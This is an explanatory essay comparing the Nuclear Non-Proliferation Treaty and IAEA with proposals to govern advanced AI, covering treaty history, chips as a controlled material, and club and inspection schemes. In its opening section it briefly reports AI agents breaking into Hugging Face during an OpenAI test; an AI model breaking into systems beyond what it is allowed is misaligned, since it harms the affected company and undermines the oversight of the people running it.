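# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a Model for Regulating AI, and the Objection That Such Regimes Are Fantastical

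## The comparison and the two technologies behind it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a 1968 agreement, in force since 1970, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers accept other duties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it to check that material is not diverted to weapons. Since 2023, politicians, AI executives and researchers have proposed the treaty, the agency or both as models for international limits on advanced AI. Critics reply that the treaty's aim was narrower than its admirers suppose, that AI is unsuited to such a treaty, or that a worldwide regime of this kind is a fantasy.

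In September 2026 the question of international limits on AI reached the UN Security Council. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reports that after AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". It adds that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared the same day that AI must stay under human control. President Trump then told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Two days after the declaration, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", according to BNN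 Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Advocates are proposing the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI at a time when the nuclear regime is itself weakening. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the yearly assessment from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed final document.

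### From uranium to a bomb

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, and only a few materials, called fissile materials, are suitable. In practice, these are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024), a primer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the shortage of these materials as the main constraint on building a bomb.

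A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is no use for a bomb. These two isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different masses, behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants use the difference in mass to separate them. Most plants now turn the uranium into a gas and spin it through long chains of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically run on uranium containing 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235. At 20 percent or more, uranium counts as highly enriched and is potentially usable in a weapon, though weapons-grade uranium is usually 90 percent or more. A commercial plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators reconfigure it, which makes inspection harder.

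Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Operators make it by bombarding uranium with neutrons in a reactor, then separate it chemically from the spent fuel in a step called reprocessing. Reprocessing is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work behind heavy shielding with remote-handling equipment.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. A table in a document held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives this as 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium. A strong person could therefore carry the finished material for one weapon, but making it takes tonnes of feedstock and an industrial plant. Most governments have none of the finished material,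 but the Union of Concerned Scientists puts world stocks in 2024 at 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. At 8 kilograms each, the plutonium alone amounts to nearly 69,000 significant quantities.

### From chips to a model

An advanced AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers used in that calculation, of which there are often hundreds of billions. Developers start with random weights and then train the model. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer, or solutions that pass a program's checks.

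Nearly all the effort in training a model goes into arithmetic. Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do this arithmetic, and developers count it in operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 17 days. The leading models need far more operations, so their makers build data centres that draw as much electricity as a city.

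In proposals to regulate AI on the nuclear model, chips take the place of fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, traces this argument to Sastry and colleagues. They argue that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They also concede that chips are harder to detect than fissile material because they give off no radiation, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

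The second weak point is that model weights are easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example above is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a pocket drive. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves someone's inventory 8 kilograms short, but copying the weights leaves the original in place. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but only a handful, compared with the thousands used to train it. Better methods also keep reducing the compute required for a given level of AI ability, while a bomb of a given design still needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945.

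Nuclear weapons belong to states, while the most advanced AI belongs to companies. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which it does not. SIPRI estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles, and that Russia and the United States owned some 83 percent of those stockpiled. The leading AI companies are a few American ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a few Chinese ones, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) reports estimates that the American companies lead by six to twelve months. These estimates are rough, but even twelve months is shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests.

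### How the comparison arose

People had compared AI with the bomb for years before 2023, mostly in academic papers, but that spring proposals for arms control reached a general audience. In late March, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published an article in TIME that called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He treated nuclear war as a lesser danger than advanced AI. Yet much of what he described was an arms control regime, and a stricter one than the NPT, since no state would keep the technology.

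Two months later the idea came from OpenAI, a company that was building such systems. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Röhrlich, recounts that Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. On 22 May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with two colleagues, proposed "something like an IAEA" for work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The agency would inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. The text also contains an early version of the objection that such regimes are fantastical. It said that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something close to "a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not succeed. Altman and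 his colleagues thought that inspection was feasible and prohibition probably was not, and people still divide along that line.

At the end of May, hundreds of AI experts and executives signed a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which put the danger on the same level as nuclear war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited such warnings at a press briefing on 12 June, which the United Nations transcribed in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. Asked about a new agency, he said he would favour one inspired by the IAEA, which he praised as a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create it.

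OpenAI and Guterres had cited the IAEA as a model, not the NPT. Inspectors need a commitment to check, and for most states that commitment is the NPT. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what states would commit to, which is the harder part.

Since then the comparison has spread well beyond the people who want limits. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that it has "won out" over some fifty rivals, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and is "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. She thinks it is steering policy off course. Several of her examples are about racing to build AI rather than limiting it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to race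 for advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race "Manhattan Project 2". The Manhattan Project and the NPT are part of the same history, about a quarter of a century apart, but people cite the first to argue for racing and the second to argue for limits.

Hatz finds a similar spread among scholars. Early studies tended to look at the 1940s, when physicists and statesmen first tried to deal with nuclear weapons, and more recent ones at the IAEA, the NPT and later arms treaties. She mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it also helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is fair, but it is a weaker claim than saying that a nuclear treaty is a model for regulating AI.

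### Three claims in one comparison

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the agency that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Such an argument depends on three separate claims: that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that similar means could control it, and that states would agree to use them. People often conflate these claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

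Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told the Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Röhrlich reports the usual reply, that nobody has hard scientific evidence of such a risk and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. She also considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Even if AI does pose such a danger to humanity, it does not follow that anyone can contain it. In a 2023 text, OpenAI took the possibility of human extinction seriously but doubted that anyone could stop the technology.

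Whether similar means would work depends on chips, data centres and inspectors, and one can think they would work without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, largely because of military and economic rivalry. Critics often say that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich objects that the nuclear line was never so clear, since most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where it lay, and governments had to negotiate it. This supports the comparison somewhat, but it doesn't address the problem that model weights can be copied.

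Governments have a reason to sign an agreement limiting a weapon that could destroy them, but if a technology promises lasting superiority, whoever is ahead has a reason to refuse. Trump gave more or less that reason at the UN when he said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, hold that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further. Röhrlich's reading of the IAEA's history is compatible with this. She writes that the instruments that came into use were the ones states were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones available.

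The main camps differ over which of these claims they accept. Some people want an agreement that would leave the most advanced AI with a few supervised states and keep it from everyone else. This is the proposal closest to the NPT. Others want a ban on superintelligence that would bind every state, including the most powerful. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to impose one now, without waiting for another warning. Some critics accept that the NPT worked tolerably well but deny that we can learn much about regulating software from a treaty built around a scarce metal. The most sceptical think that no such regime would win the consent of the great powers or survive the first serious violation.

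## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids, permits and promises

The idea behind the NPT came from Ireland, a small neutral country with no nuclear industry. Frank Aiken, its minister for external affairs, put it to the UN General Assembly in September 1958. In the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll explains that Aiken saw disarmament talks at a standstill and wanted a smaller step that might happen. Aiken thought nuclear war would become much more likely if more than three or four countries had the bomb. He proposed that the nuclear powers promise not to supply the weapons to other countries, which would in turn promise not to make them.

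NATO governments disliked this because the United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with them. Aiken withdrew his first draft resolution and secured a vote that year on only one paragraph, which acknowledged that more nuclear states would be bad for peace. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. Support then grew, and the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960) won 68 votes, with 26 abstentions.

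In December 1961 the Assembly called unanimously for an international agreement. According to *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin (Dublin)* (Ronan, 1961), France would not vote for the resolution, so the Irish delegation arranged for the Assembly to adopt it by acclamation, which spared France from abstaining. The delegation also declined to co-sponsor a Swedish proposal on refusing to host other countries' nuclear weapons, because it felt it could not ask states to turn down the help of a nuclear-armed ally. Aiken told the committee that stopping the weapons from spreading was much easier than persuading their owners to give them up, and the treaty rests on the same judgement.

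### Why the superpowers wanted it

Washington and Moscow both expected many more nuclear powers. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who runs a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, recalls President Kennedy's warning in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. A month earlier, the defence secretary had given Kennedy a secret forecast of eight new nuclear states within ten years, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany.

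The Soviet Union was most afraid of West Germany. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces this fear through the American and Soviet records. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, in its later form a fleet of NATO warships with nuclear missiles and crews of mixed nationality. One purpose was to give the West Germans enough of a say that they would not want a bomb of their own. Soviet leaders thought the fleet would bring West Germany closer to having one. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, predicted that the Germans would get the alliance to decide by majority vote and so remove the American veto. In December 1964 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that Moscow would regard the fleet as a hostile act.

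In August 1965 the United States submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. It would have barred transfers of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a jointly owned fleet. The Soviet Union responded in September by submitting its own draft to the UN General Assembly, which would have denied non-nuclear states any part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Taken literally, that could have outlawed NATO's existing arrangements. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, guessed in October that the Soviets might drop this language if the Americans dropped the fleet.

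A year later, in September 1966, American and Soviet negotiators spent a week in New York working on the wording of the treaty's first two articles and made roughly the trade that Keeny had foreseen. They took longer to agree on inspections. In August 1967 the two governments circulated a joint text with the inspections article left blank, and they filled it in the following January. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and Aiken was invited to sign first, according to *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

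### The bargain, article by article

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published online by the UN's disarmament office, has eleven articles, and its structure depends on a definition in Article IX. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the five recognised powers meet that test. No other country can qualify by building weapons now, so India or Pakistan could join only by promising to give theirs up. Changing the definition would take an amendment, which any of the five can block.

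Article I bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", including alliances and each other. It also bars them from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. The ban on help is narrower than the ban on transfer because it does not stop one recognised power from assisting another, as the United States has long assisted Britain.

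In Article II, the other parties make the matching promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot get around the ban by saying its bomb is for excavation. But the treaty does not define "nuclear weapon" or "manufacture", so it is open to argument how much design work a government may do before it has begun to manufacture a weapon.

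Article III, on verification, requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's accounting and inspections, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. But every member, including those five, must require safeguards when it exports nuclear material, or specialised equipment for producing fissile material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state, even one outside the treaty.

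In return, non-nuclear-weapon states got two promises about technology. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs, though they could not own the devices. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear blasts, and non-nuclear states did not want to miss out. Nobody ever set up a service to provide these explosions, and the article is now of only historical interest.

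People often overstate the disarmament pledge in Article VI. Every member, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article specifies no deadline, number of warheads, or procedure for deciding whether a member is negotiating in good faith.

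Lawyers disagree about how much Article VI, the treaty's disarmament article, requires. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, takes the article to require real progress. Some scholars think the court went beyond the text, but Hood argues that this makes little difference in the long run, since states that negotiate properly will eventually reach disarmament. That seems too hopeful, because governments can negotiate honestly for decades and still not agree, especially when each thinks its survival is at stake.

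Article X lets any member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are, but it does not need anyone's permission. The treaty also does not require a departing country to return the reactors, enrichment plants or material it acquired as a member. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal.

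### What lies outside the prohibitions

Specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, from vertical proliferation, the growth of arsenals in states that already have them. The treaty's firm prohibitions all concern horizontal proliferation. It addresses arsenals only in Article VI and in the good intentions stated in its preamble. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons, and Robichaud notes in Asterisk that at the end of the Cold War they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

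No article forbids the use of nuclear weapons either. The preamble recalls the UN Charter's rule against the threat or use of force, but that rule applies to force with any weapon. Countries that were renouncing nuclear weapons wanted some protection from those that had them. They got assurances in a separate resolution, which the Security Council passed twelve days before the treaty's signing.

Non-nuclear-weapon states may also enrich uranium and separate plutonium if they do so for peaceful purposes and under safeguards. Article IV does not mention either process by name, and American governments have at times denied that it creates a specific right to enrich. That position is hard to reconcile with Article III, which allows trade in equipment for producing fissile material under safeguards and requires members not to hamper that trade. It would be odd to regulate the export of equipment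 that the buyer was not allowed to use. The treaty also does not forbid every military use of nuclear energy, since a reactor that powers a submarine is not an explosive device.

This is a large gap for anyone worried about breakout, a rapid move from a permitted position to a forbidden one. Robichaud writes that a state can keep all its obligations and still be "a screw's turn" from a weapon. The negotiators accepted that risk because countries such as West Germany and Japan would not have given up an industry they expected to be important. The NPT lets a country come very close to a weapon, and anyone designing a similar agreement for AI would have to decide how close a country may come to the forbidden system.

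The treaty binds only its members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they never promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states must not give them such weapons or help them make any, and every member must require safeguards on the nuclear goods it sells them. But the treaty has no mechanism for stopping a country that stays out and builds a bomb itself.

### The dispute over American bombs in allied countries

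The United States has kept nuclear weapons in Europe since 1954. Hood lists the present hosts as Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, none of which is a nuclear-weapon state. The weapons stay in American custody in peacetime, but allied crews train to use them, and in a war the American president could release them to those crews.

Whether this breaks Articles I and II depends mostly on the word "transfer". If it means moving a weapon to another place, then flying a bomb to Belgium is a transfer. NATO governments take it to mean handing over possession or control, and in peacetime the United States hands over neither. The American position is that the treaty would no longer apply in a war.

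Washington set out this position in a paper it gave the Soviets on 28 April 1967. According to Alberque, they took it without comment and did not raise the subject again in the Geneva talks. He concludes that the two governments deliberately wrote the articles to let NATO's arrangements continue. The strongest evidence is that Soviet negotiators in New York dropped all their proposed bans on allied "participation" in nuclear arrangements, access to the weapons, training in their use and their placement on allied soil. Alberque was a NATO official when he wrote this, but his account relies on the archives, and Russian specialists tell a fairly similar story. PIR Center (2025), a Moscow think tank, calls the compromise essential to concluding the treaty, though it adds that the Soviet Union only "allegedly" accepted it.

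Hood does not dispute most of this history, but she objects that a treaty among many states means what all its negotiators understood it to mean, and many of them did not know about the American paper. The United States published its interpretation on 9 July 1968, eight days after the signing began, by which time 56 states had signed. In 1999 a Swedish diplomat said that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. At Geneva, Czechoslovakia's delegate had praised the articles for leaving no loopholes, while India's had complained that they did not deal with stationing or training at all. India had objected early on to a treaty that divided countries into three classes, with nuclear states in one, their allies in another and the rest in a third.

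The American officials who wrote the wording knew it was fragile. In April 1968 Nicholas Katzenbach, the State Department's second-ranking official, wrote to the defence secretary that the treaty did not explicitly approve the NATO arrangements, because the Soviets would not agree to say so. Hood concludes that neither the text nor its history can settle whether stationing, training and joint planning are legal. But she thinks the wartime exception fails, because the treaty has no clause that suspends it in war and its members agreed in 1985 that they wanted to prevent further proliferation "under any circumstances". Colangelo (2025) argues instead, in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, that certain sharing arrangements are lawful.

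Since 2014 Russia has accused NATO of violating the treaty. In 2023 it began to station its own nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Putin defended this by saying that the Americans had done the same for decades, which makes the Russian complaint hard to accept as sincere. The drafting history supports the American view of stationing against Russia's, but it is a much weaker argument against the countries that signed before the United States told them how it read the text.

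A similar problem could easily come up with AI. Suppose a treaty let a few states keep the most advanced models but forbade them to transfer the weights. An ally might still use such a model every day through a data centre it did not control, and negotiators would have to decide whether that counted as a transfer. The states that negotiated the NPT reached agreement by leaving the equivalent question vague, and governments have argued about it ever since.

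### From 25 years to for ever

Article X initially gave the treaty a term of 25 years because several countries, including Italy and West Germany, were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons permanently before seeing how the bargain turned out. A conference would then decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The members also hold a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working.

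France and China stayed out for most of that first term and joined only in 1992. The treaty recognised both as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested before 1967, but it did not bind them until they joined. China attacked the treaty as a device of the superpowers, while France refused to sign but said it would act as if it had. The treaty therefore bound only three of the five recognised powers for its first 22 years, and Robichaud compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Membership among other countries grew faster, from 46 to 91 by the first review conference in 1975, and is now about 190.

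At a conference in New York on 11 May 1995, the treaty's members decided without a vote to extend it indefinitely. This was a considerable concession by the non-nuclear states, because a fixed extension would have let them threaten to leave if the nuclear powers did not disarm. In exchange they got tougher reviews, a set of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. States agreed on the text of a test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been established.

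### The treaty that does ban nuclear weapons

Frustration with Article VI eventually led to another treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it entered into force in January 2021. It applies the same ban to every member.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Only the five recognised powers may have nuclear weapons | No member may have them |
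| Use | No article on use | No member may use them or threaten to |
| Foreign weapons on a member's soil | Members disagree about what the text means | No member may allow them |
| Disarmament | Members must negotiate, with no deadline | A nuclear-armed state that joins must destroy its arsenal on a binding timetable |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and longer if the state is at war |
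| Membership | About 190 states, including the five | More than 70 states, none of them nuclear-armed |

The last row shows the obvious weakness of the newer treaty. Its members had no nuclear weapons to give up, and most had already renounced them as non-nuclear members of the NPT. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The great powers signed the NPT because it let them keep their arsenals.

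The NPT lets some states keep nuclear weapons, so it is not a ban, and it does not prove that the world can agree to do without a technology. Taken literally, "an NPT for AI" would let some governments keep the dangerous systems. Miotti's call to prohibit superintelligence everywhere is closer to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and it faces the same difficulty of getting the states that matter most to join.

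People who say the NPT failed often point to the bombs of India, Israel and Pakistan. These countries refused to sign the treaty, so they broke no promise under it, but their bombs still count against the treaty as policy. Its preamble refers to preventing the "wider dissemination of nuclear weapons", and Aiken was worried about the number of nuclear powers, whether or not they had signed anything. The superpowers' huge arsenals are weaker evidence of failure, because the treaty never set a limit on them. Since the 1970s, many non-nuclear members have complained that the five recognised nuclear powers have not negotiated seriously about giving up their arsenals, and that complaint does have a basis in the treaty's text.

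## The case for keeping the most advanced AI among a few supervised states

Several proposals for AI deliberately copy the inequality in the NPT. They would let a few states keep the most advanced systems, subject to rules, and prevent other states or groups from acquiring them. Powerful governments are more likely to agree to this than to the more ambitious worldwide halt that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

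### A club on the treaty's pattern

The proposal closest to the NPT is "NPT+", which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager describe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). A few states would have the technology, stop it from spreading further and agree among themselves on norms for using it. Countries that went without it would receive economic help. This could include access through an API, a service that lets customers send requests to a model while its weights stay on the owner's machines.

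Emery-Xu and colleagues surveyed attempts to govern dangerous technologies. For technologies with military uses, they found that the only approach involving many states with a strong precedent was to keep the technology among a few supervised states. They think great powers like this approach because it protects their lead. It is also easier to police than a general limit, since officials can watch goods crossing borders instead of searching one another's laboratories. Cheating matters less too, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did. Some versions don't even need the consent of the countries they restrict, as American export controls on chips have shown.

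They also expect such a club to decay. Excluded countries resent what they lose, companies inside the club want to sell to them, and governments forgive violations by friendly states. After the Cold War, the strict Western system of export controls on the Soviet bloc gave way to a weaker one, the Wassenaar Arrangement. A club may take more work to maintain as the danger it was meant to address seems to recede.

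The bigger problem is that NPT+ does little about risks taken by states inside the club. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead added little, and they were eventually able to agree to cut their arsenals. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't know whether the gains from more advanced AI will shrink in the same way. If developers learn to build controllable systems and gain only a little by going beyond them, a small club might be enough. If each advance brings another large advantage, club members will keep taking risks, and excluding everyone else will only reduce the number of states doing so. Anyone whose main fear is an accident in a leading laboratory should therefore want more than NPT+.

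### Chips as the controlled material

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a version that would require more of the leading states. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, which led to the IAEA. States that joined would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and working together to keep non-members from undercutting the rules.

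The proposed regime would control access to advanced chips, much as the nuclear regime controls enriched uranium. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and to rented computing power.

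An international body would agree on safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and governments would presumably also use their spies. Unlike under the NPT, the strongest members would be subject to the same standards and monitoring as the rest.

O'Keefe acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and the plan works best if private companies build the most advanced AI and governments police them in good faith. A government building such systems for its own military would have to police itself. The arrangement would also be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and did not join.

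In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also want to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their non-proliferation plan is meant for terrorists and small pariah states, however, so Brazil or India could go on building advanced AI. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

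The plan consists mostly of keeping track of chips. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and officials would have to be told of every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the chips were still there. They would also check that old chips were scrapped, not secretly resold. Chips could time signals from several known points to establish their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could shut itself down. The plan also calls for better protection of model weights and for safeguards against misuse.

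Hendrycks and colleagues credit the NPT with uniting the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but its drafters were worried about states such as West Germany. They also cite a better precedent, the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped contain poorly guarded weapons material in Russia after the Soviet collapse. Russia could benefit from the programme without accepting a lower status. Their plan likewise avoids most of the unfairness of a two-class treaty, but it does little to limit the number of states with advanced AI.

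### Inspecting the leaders

Sam Altman has favoured something like the IAEA since 2023. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 he described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, lists them as an international agency, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. Altman leaned towards the agency and rejected the single company. Under the agency, developers could continue their research but would have to accept international inspections and safety limits once a model passed a certain level of capability. He also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree.

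Altman's public statements have been less specific about an agency. At the Security Council in September, he asked for common standards for testing models and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the laboratories to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). An agreement among laboratories could come sooner than a treaty, but it would not bind governments.

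Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also spoken favourably of an IAEA-like monitor, but his latest proposal, made in July 2026, is for an American-led standards body based on FINRA, through which the US brokerage industry polices itself. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. The industry would pay for it and the US government would oversee it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). Although the proposal has international aims, the regulator would be American, and Beijing has no obvious reason to trust it.

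The IAEA does its most intrusive inspections in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, whereas an "IAEA for AI" of the kind Altman proposed would most intrusively inspect the leaders in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat inspection of the leading powers as a separate proposal from NPT+, and a harder one, since great powers have not submitted to anything so invasive. The two proposals are compatible, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) includes both. But the IAEA's record of inspecting Japan or Brazil is weak evidence that anyone could inspect the United States or China.

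### Paying for restraint with knowledge

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when a trade like the one in Article IV, peaceful technology in return for restraint, could prevent a race for AI.

In one model, two states, a leader and a laggard, choose in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery, which brings in income from then on. Any discovery may be transformative AI. The first state to reach it gains in every later period, and the other loses. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

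Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either cheats, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing the research, the leader is sure of arriving first, and there are fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

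Whether both states would accept the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the worked examples, research succeeds in 40 percent of periods and one discovery in ten is decisive, so a leader researching alone would need 25 periods on average to make a decisive discovery. Both states prefer the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. The leader would rather race once it is three or more ahead, because the laggard hardly threatens it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears only when the stakes are high. If losing does a quarter as much harm, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

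They also find cases in which a leader can keep a rival out of the race by sharing knowledge but not by paying cash. A leader that pays cash keeps pulling ahead until the rival is too weak to resume the race, and then the leader can stop paying. The rival foresees this and turns the money down. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

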